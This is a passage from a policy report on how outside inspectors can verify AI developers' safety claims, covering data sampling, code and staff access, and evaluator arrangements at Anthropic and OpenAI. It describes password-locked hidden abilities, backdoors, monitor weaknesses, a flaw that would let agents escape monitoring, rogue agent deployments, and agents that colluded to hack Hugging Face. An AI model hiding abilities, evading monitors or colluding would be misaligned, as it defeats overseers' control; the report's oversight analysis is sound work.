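where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every bad file. With 10,000 files, of which 50 are bad, 200 draws catch at least one about 64 per cent of the time, and 600 draws about 95 per cent. An inspector can therefore be fairly confident after reading 6 per cent of the files.

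The result depends heavily on how many bad files there are. If the developer packs all the viral genomes into one large file, *k* falls to 1, and the chance of finding it in 600 draws is only 6 per cent. The inspector should therefore sample records or blocks of equal size instead of files, so that the developer cannot lower the chance of detection by repacking the data. If a single genome would break the rule, the inspector needs to search all the data.

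The developer also must not know the sample in advance. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training runs, requires the developer to commit to its evidence before a public source of random numbers determines which stretches of the run the auditors will repeat. An inspector sampling data could follow the same order.

Refusals can undo all of this. If the developer may choose 5 per cent of the files to withhold, it can include all 50 bad files in the 500 it withholds, and the inspector will find nothing however many of the rest they read. Letting the developer refuse 5 per cent of the sampled files after the draw is hardly safer, because a sample of 600 contains three bad files on average and the developer could refuse 30.

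When a developer refuses access, inspectors therefore need another way to check, as arms control treaties already require for places that a host closes off. Software could search the withheld files and report only matches, or a second inspector under stricter rules could read some of them. Hiding the bad files among the withheld ones concentrates them, which makes them easier to find. If the second inspector picked 30 of the 500 withheld files at random, the chance of catching at least one bad file would be about 96 per cent.

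Sampling can also leak secrets, such as the developer's recipe for mixing its data, which is short even though the data are huge. Charnock and colleagues list data selection methods among the things a competitor could copy. Someone who reads 600 random files can estimate the share of code or scientific papers in the whole collection to within about four percentage points. The developer could avoid this by having the inspector draw a fixed number of files from each part of the collection, whatever its size. The inspector would then have to calculate the chance of detection separately for each part, and would probably need more draws.

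### Code and architecture

Training code shows how the developer made the model. An inspector can read it to check that a filter ran on every file, that the company used the method it declared, and that the code doesn't treat certain inputs specially. The last check matters because a model can hide an ability until it receives a password. Fine-tuning may not reveal the ability, since a good password lock may leave no trace of it for further training to strengthen. Harack and colleagues think that inspecting the code and searching the data might reveal the password, but they are not sure that even skilled people with full access would catch a developer who cheated carefully.

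They also say this code may be the most sensitive thing a developer declares, because it contains many of the developer's discoveries. A locked room and a ban on copying, as in American patent cases, prevent an inspector from taking the text but not the ideas. The best protection is to show only the part that bears on the claim. For the virus claim, that is the code that selects and loads the data. The code that sets the learning method and the model's structure can stay hidden if the inspector can confirm that it takes in no other data.

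An inspector can answer some questions about architecture without reading code. For example, if a rule limits model size, the inspector needs only the number of weights, which they can estimate by dividing the file size by the number of bytes per weight.

Automated checks can replace some of the reading, but when the verifier writes and runs a check for a particular technique, the result reveals whether the developer uses it. A long series of checks would reveal much of the developer's method. The developer will therefore want to read each check before agreeing to it, but a dishonest developer could then write code that passes. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over this, and admit that they do not know where the process would end.

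One suggestion is for inspectors to run the code, without reading it, on small datasets they already know and measure how the resulting models improve with size. If the company's large model scored far below the trend, the company might be hiding something. The idea is promising, but it takes computing time, and a trend from small models may not hold for a large one. Another suggestion is delayed release, in which the developer gives the verifier a fingerprint of its code now and publishes the code a few years later, when it is no longer worth much to rivals. That would be too late to stop a dangerous model, but the prospect of discovery might deter a company that expects to be around in a few years.

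### Staff

Employees can help inspectors check that there is nothing else to find, which is the claim that files support least well. An engineer may know of a second dataset, an undeclared training run, or a test that managers cancelled when the early results looked bad. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international agreements on AI, three of which depend on people: interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. They regard the first two as relatively simple, and neither requires new technology.

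An inspector would interview people separately and compare their accounts with each other and with the records. If 20 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing it, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them would. In practice the chances are not independent, and a company that planned to cheat would tell as few people as possible and choose loyal ones. Harack and colleagues warn that it could also keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the inspectors. The inspector should therefore choose whom to interview from a full list of staff, including people who have recently left.

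Interviews can reveal more secrets than any document, because an employee explaining a decision may also explain the method behind it. The two sides can agree on the subjects beforehand and let the employee decline questions outside them. Having a company lawyer present would protect secrets better, but would also discourage employees from reporting violations. It might be better to hold the interview in private and let the company ask afterward whether the inspector learned anything outside the agreed subjects, but not what the employee said about compliance. Employees also need legal protection, because few will report violations without it.

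### How deep should access go?

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match the standards the Code describes as best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. AL1 is black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. AL2 is grey-box access, with a partial view of the model's internals, and AL3 is white-box access.

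| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities | Full activations and gradients (how each weight affects the output), fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own goals |
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dangerous topics included | Nothing more | Detailed contents and methods of selection |
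| Company's own evaluations | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Even AL1 requires more than its position on the scale suggests, since outside evaluators had only about a week with two of Anthropic's models in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no trial in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model.

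The proposal's levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, so they fit other claims less well. At AL1, an inspector checking the virus claim would receive a list of the topics that the company left out of its training data. That list only restates the claim, and the inspector would have no way to test it. The inspector would need controlled querying of datasets, which the proposal elsewhere counts as comprehensive disclosure, but would not need the activations.

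The case for looking beyond a model's inputs and outputs is strongest for rare behaviour. A model accepts more prompts than anyone could try, so an evaluator may never find the one that triggers a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input). Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. With access to the model's internals, evaluators can search systematically for prompts, alter activations to see what changes, or look for internal signs that the model is performing below its ability. Charnock and colleagues add that background information cannot replace this access, since some backdoors would be very hard to find from outside even with the full dataset.

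Deeper access has limits, though. It matters less for averages, such as the unfairness between groups that Goyal and colleagues measured, than for rare events. Evaluators also need time to use what they receive, so full access for only three days is of limited use. And an inspector who finds no sign of deception in the activations has learned something, but can't conclude that the model is honest.

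### Which kinds of access are most dangerous?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has tried to chart the risks of each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, with support from Google. They rate a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Their matrix covers eight kinds of access and eight risks, and these are the parts most relevant to an inspector:

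| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

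Simply questioning the model carries a medium risk of theft because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Hurel and colleagues rate access to the training data as a high risk for copying because they count it as including the methods used to prepare the data. Their matrix has no separate row for training code or staff interviews, so a company that used it as a checklist could overlook both.

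The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often things go wrong, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Their study also leaves out government regulators. A regulator's inspectors might be less likely to sell a secret to a competitor, but a foreign company would worry more about them spying.

Changing weights gets the highest risk ratings overall, but most of that danger is avoidable. An inspector can fine-tune a separate copy of the model, which the developer deletes afterwards, so the changes never reach customers. The copy still needs guarding while it exists, because criminals would most like to steal a version without safeguards.

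Hurel and colleagues also recommend passwords that expire automatically, environments from which nobody can export files, and logs of everything an evaluator does. The logs are a good defence against theft, but a developer that reads them will see the test questions and can work out what the inspector suspects. It could then prepare its next model for the same test, as in the experiment by Luck and colleagues. The two sides could have a third party keep the logs sealed and open them only if there is evidence of a leak.

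## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see at AI companies?

AI companies first brought in outside evaluators to test models shortly before release. OpenAI began with GPT-4, by letting outsiders test early checkpoints. METR did some of this early testing on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but later asked people not to say it had audited either model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work as informal pilots under a secrecy agreement. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release, and it lacked the access a proper evaluation would have needed.

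Tests of this kind measure what a model can do, but they reveal little about how the company trained it, how staff use it, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved inside the company. A developer can use a model on its own code long before customers see it, and METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was therefore not an adequate way to manage the risk (listed in METR's *Updates*). Over the next two years, evaluators moved from reading the companies' documents to working in their offices.

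### Reviews on paper

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. The report used "sabotage" to mean actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the drafts to review.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR read both the full report and the version edited for the public. It also received a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown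 the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls with staff.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. This resembles a declaration in arms control. The answers prove nothing by themselves, but once asked, a company can't hide a false assumption just by keeping quiet. It would have to lie, and someone may later expose the lie.

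METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be reasoning towards bad ends in simple ways that Anthropic's tests would miss. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them, which improved the report.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text and other internal material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought that Anthropic's tests might be less sensitive than they looked, because the model could sometimes tell it was being tested. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that its confidence rested partly on public evidence, since the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

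Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a review of another of its risk reports that spring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Reviewers in this position rely mainly on questions because the company puts together the material they review. By reading carefully, they can find a weak step in the argument, but they will struggle to find an incident that nobody wrote down or a test that the company left out.

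METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further, because METR could also work with unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one on all four.

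METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This report covered whole companies instead of single models, which suits the risk better because a dangerous model may never be released to the public. METR, a small nonprofit, also received secrets from four direct rivals, and it avoided inviting comparisons between them.

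### Onto the premises

In the same months, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and protect itself from them. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to these systems and made staff available to answer questions. He found and reported several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published its account in late March. None severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

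That report described many of the systems that Rein attacked. METR had reviewed the description two weeks before publishing Rein's results, and the weaknesses he found were new. Evaluators who may only read about a safeguard have to assume that it works roughly as described, because they can't test it by attacking it.

OpenAI allowed a similar test that summer, with tighter security. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Most of these precautions were similar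 to those in the British and Norwegian warhead exercises.

The two researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI later said it had patched every weakness that affected its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so it had changed by the time they published in October. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the pilot was meant to find out what deep access for outsiders might look like, not to give the public a full view of the system.

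While this pilot was running, OpenAI admitted a second group because in July its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The hack happened during an experiment meant to measure the agents' skill at exploiting software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done and why, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

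OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and the seven questions they were to answer. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and how it had investigated the affair. The investigators first visited for two days at the end of July, then wrote a report questioning how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in August. In their second report, they complained that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI supplied a broader set and invited them again. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each the full record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

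This exercise shows more clearly than any other why inspectors need to come back. If OpenAI had held the evaluators to the original two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from a narrower set of transcripts that the company had picked. Even with six days each, the three evaluators had to get through about 72 very long transcripts per person per day. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. More access would not have helped them much without more time.

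### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had moved in. They have Anthropic's hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

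Anthropic does not show outside evaluators customer data, legally privileged communications, or the architecture of its models. It worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. But according to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Each exclusion is easy to defend but could hide something important. Customers' conversations are private, but some of a model's worst behaviour will occur in them. Clients need to speak freely to their lawyers, but a company that has lawyers investigate an accident can often claim privilege over much of what the lawyers write. Architecture has little to do with whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules, but it could matter a great deal if a new design let models do more reasoning without writing it down, because monitors that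 read the written reasoning would miss more.

A workable compromise would be to let evaluators ask narrow questions about excluded material. They could learn whether a new version of a model reasons in text as much as the last one did without seeing its architecture, and they could read a customer's conversation with the names removed. Anthropic's promise to share architecture in serious cases partly achieves this, but the company decides which cases are serious.

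In return for this access, the METR team accepted binding confidentiality obligations. It also works separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. The same kind of need-to-know limit protected METR's secrets when an attacker stole one of its keys. It also reduces the risk that one evaluator will carry ideas between rival developers.

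METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers: the lowest allows narrow investigations, and the middle one provides more information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It was also in talks with Hugging Face and with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

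### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation gets only what its assignment requires, and the assignments differ a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, set out the assignments' terms.

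Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the largest assignment. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI checking four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke models to attempt it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The team can question checkpoints and see relevant training data, test results and behaviour that monitors have flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the team will see code, as well as reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

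The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is a claim of absence, so it is hard to verify for the same reasons as the virus claim. Flagged behaviour includes only what the monitors caught, so to look for other attempts Apollo would have to search or sample the unflagged records. Its access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

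METR is tasked with looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and within those limits it sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle to a second, wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

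Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This gives outsiders access to the internals of a closed model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial that had done so. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

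The table sets these arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | People, time and place | What they could see | Limits on access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Work from documents, written answers and calls | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, sample test data | Papers and answers only | Agreed that the risk was low |
| METR's review for Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Work from documents | Unredacted report and other internal material | Material that Anthropic supplied | Agreed that the risk was very low, but doubted some tests |
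| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Relevant internal systems, with help from staff | Some of the monitoring and security systems | Weaknesses found and reported |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Best internal models with raw reasoning, private information | Any company could withdraw silently | Small rogue deployments plausible, robust ones not |
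| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August 2026, escorted on site | Code, documents, some technical staff | OpenAI's devices, which stayed on site | Weaknesses found and reported |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three people for six days on site, July and August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Dates and questions set by OpenAI | About 700 agents had joined the attack |
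| METR at Anthropic | Six people from October 2026, with company hardware and offices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No customer data, privileged material or architecture | Work continuing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, inside the company | Checkpoints, code, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Two reports promised |
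| METR at OpenAI | Agreed in November 2026 | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run | Assessment to come |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Alignment tests, results, models, safety documents | Tests from late in training | Second assessment intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded in the company | Internal workings of models in training | Work aimed mainly at OpenAI's own researchers | Findings to follow as work proceeds |

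### The dispute over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this on 12 September, the day of Amodei's proposal, when he pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. When the company published the terms in November, many safety researchers said they fell far short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

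Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the four organisations assessing OpenAI have very narrow scopes. Only two seem able to talk to employees, and those two may speak only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

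The restriction on conversations is the most damaging. An engineer who knows about a cancelled test is unlikely to report it if the assessor must tell the company before doing anything else. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but only people it already knows about.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar complaint. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were having such conversations after a public promise. OpenAI said the firings involved improper sharing of information with outside safety researchers. Mowshowitz observes that remaining employees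 may now be more nervous about talking to an assessor, whether or not the firings were justified.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no set standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under a White House accord on advanced AI. This may be true, since the accord and Altman's pledge were separate promises.

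The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since an employee who could not read Slack or talk to most colleagues would find it hard to do the job. Ahmad's defence also has some force. Six specialists who spend four months on four claims may learn more about those claims than a general team that has to follow everything, and Apollo will see training records that few outsiders have seen. But evaluators with narrow assignments can't find problems that nobody thought to include. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four claims covers the basic question of whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

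At Anthropic, METR may look at whatever the risk teams can see unless it belongs to an excluded category, whereas an assessor at OpenAI may look only at what the agreement includes. If an unexpected document mentions a second training run, METR's team can probably look it up that afternoon, while an assessor at OpenAI may have to ask to renegotiate the scope, which would reveal what the assessor suspects. A list of exclusions is therefore the better basis for an inspection meant to find surprises, and a list of inclusions is adequate for testing a claim that both sides have defined.

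### Can six people inspect a frontier developer?

Even generous access is of limited use to a team that is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that evaluators with an employee's access have as much to read as an employee does, and that a team that also has to design its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell thought the comparison weakened the company's case, because bank examiners have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of experience.

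John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, was more pleased, calling the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect, and it is bringing in other evaluators for particular subjects.

Krell is probably right about a full audit. Huawei's British centre had a few dozen people who spent years on one company's products, and it could still offer only limited assurance. But a small team can pick its cases at random. Six people who carefully read a random tenth of the incident reports would deter concealment better than sixty who read only summaries, if the six have a complete list to draw from and stay long enough to notice missing records.

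Another complaint is that companies choose their own evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to CNA. To address this, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses the evaluator. Few organisations have the skill to do this work, so METR is involved in almost every arrangement, and a company that fell out with it would have trouble finding an equally capable replacement.

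### How close is this to managed access?

OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood looks most like a managed visit in arms control. OpenAI escorted the inspectors, controlled their devices and limited the subject of the inspection, and the public received only an agreed summary. But the full findings went to OpenAI, and there was no separate verifier to receive a conclusion. The pilot was a good security test that benefited OpenAI, but a regulator would have learned only that two competent people had found faults and that OpenAI said it had fixed them.

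The METR team at Anthropic works without escorts, so Anthropic relies on the team's duty of confidence and the three exclusions to protect sensitive information. The team can publish its own judgements with only certain redactions, which gives it more freedom to report than a chemical weapons inspector has. In the earlier reviews on paper, METR judged a case that Anthropic had written, which was closer to checking a declaration.

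None of these arrangements has an independent verifier with a right to demand more access. Chemical weapons inspectors can report a state's refusals to a council of governments, but when Anthropic withholds a model's architecture, or OpenAI declines to let Apollo interview someone, no outside body can order the company to reconsider.

Evaluators have asked for stronger terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access. Publishing those limits gives readers some protection. Apollo, for instance, will list the questions it could not assess. But this helps only if the evaluation is published, and any of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn partway through without anyone outside learning of it. By contrast, when a state refuses a challenge inspection,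 every other member of the treaty knows.

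## What may an inspector tell the public?

Evaluators inside AI companies have no independent verifier to report to, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what the evaluators publish. These reports are the weak point of the arrangement because readers can't see the evidence or the passages the company removed, and they can seldom tell whether a removed passage was important.

Even an honest company and an honest evaluator will disagree about what to cut, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. A person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters in October 2026 that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models at half the cost. Rivals would want the method, while the public has no use for it but would want to know that stronger models may arrive sooner than expected. Nobody outside the company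 can check that prediction without knowing something about the method.

### From approval to redaction

Until recently, OpenAI's contracts required outside testers to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts, in which "confidential information" covers the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract itself. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Such a review can catch real mistakes, but a company that can also withhold approval has a strong position in any dispute over a sentence it dislikes.

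A company's right to approve reports before publication can mislead the public even if every published sentence is true. If 30 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and companies block half of those 30 reports and none of the others, the public sees 85 reports, 15 of which describe a serious problem. A reader would put the rate of serious problems at about 18 per cent, when it is 30. Announcing every assessment at the start would help, because readers could then count the reports that never appeared.

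In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies feared that the evaluators' embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

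Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

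Reuters relied on unnamed sources during a negotiation, when either side might gain from a leak, but the companies' answers are compatible with much of what the sources said. A company that gives up its veto over a report can still keep a good deal of control by defining confidential information broadly, as the older OpenAI contracts did.

### The rules that emerged

Anthropic settled on three tiers of evaluators, according to CNA. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR, in the third tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

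Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and it can require redactions only in categories the two sides defined beforehand. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic already keeps all three from the METR team, so these redactions would mostly remove things the team had learned by accident or under a special exception. The real list may be longer, since Clubic reports that Anthropic also considers details of training and computing power commercial secrets.

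METR's right to criticise a redaction without revealing the redacted text is useful, because an unreasonable cut could bring Anthropic a public complaint from an organisation it had invited in. But if METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a cut was necessary, readers cannot tell who is right. In an American patent case, a judge could read the passage and decide, but neither company has appointed anyone to do that here.

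OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to its announcement of the agreements, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

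Apollo cannot publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Such a rule is reasonable because engineers misremember, and a casual remark should not appear in a public report as a fact about the company. But if an engineer mentions a test that managers cancelled before anyone wrote it down, Apollo may find no document to confirm it and would have to ask OpenAI to do so. That request could expose the engineer if few people knew about the test. Apollo would do better to look first for a calendar entry or a computing bill, and to ask for attestations in batches so that no request points to one person.

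The pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had the tightest rules. METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report to the company. The summary still included an alarming flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed the flaws would have been reckless. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose whether it had, according to CNA. They said they expected more transparency in future.

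| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older contracts | OpenAI | Confidential information, defined broadly | Nothing without approval |
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | Anything, since it must approve the report | Nothing without approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Evaluator | Redactions | May challenge them publicly |
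| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Evaluator | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | May challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI pilot, summer 2026 | Evaluators, but only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Evaluator | Confidential information, including evidence | May explain the effect on its conclusions |

### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

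On 5 November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It is the best test so far of what readers can learn from such a report. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, and internal forecasts, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to give them.

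The project, which began before Anthropic announced its three tiers, had looser rules on redaction. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on that information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but called that estimate very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view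 of the possible obstacles had changed several times.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR did publish a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss.

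Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If other developers used the roadmap, the risks that worried METR would grow.

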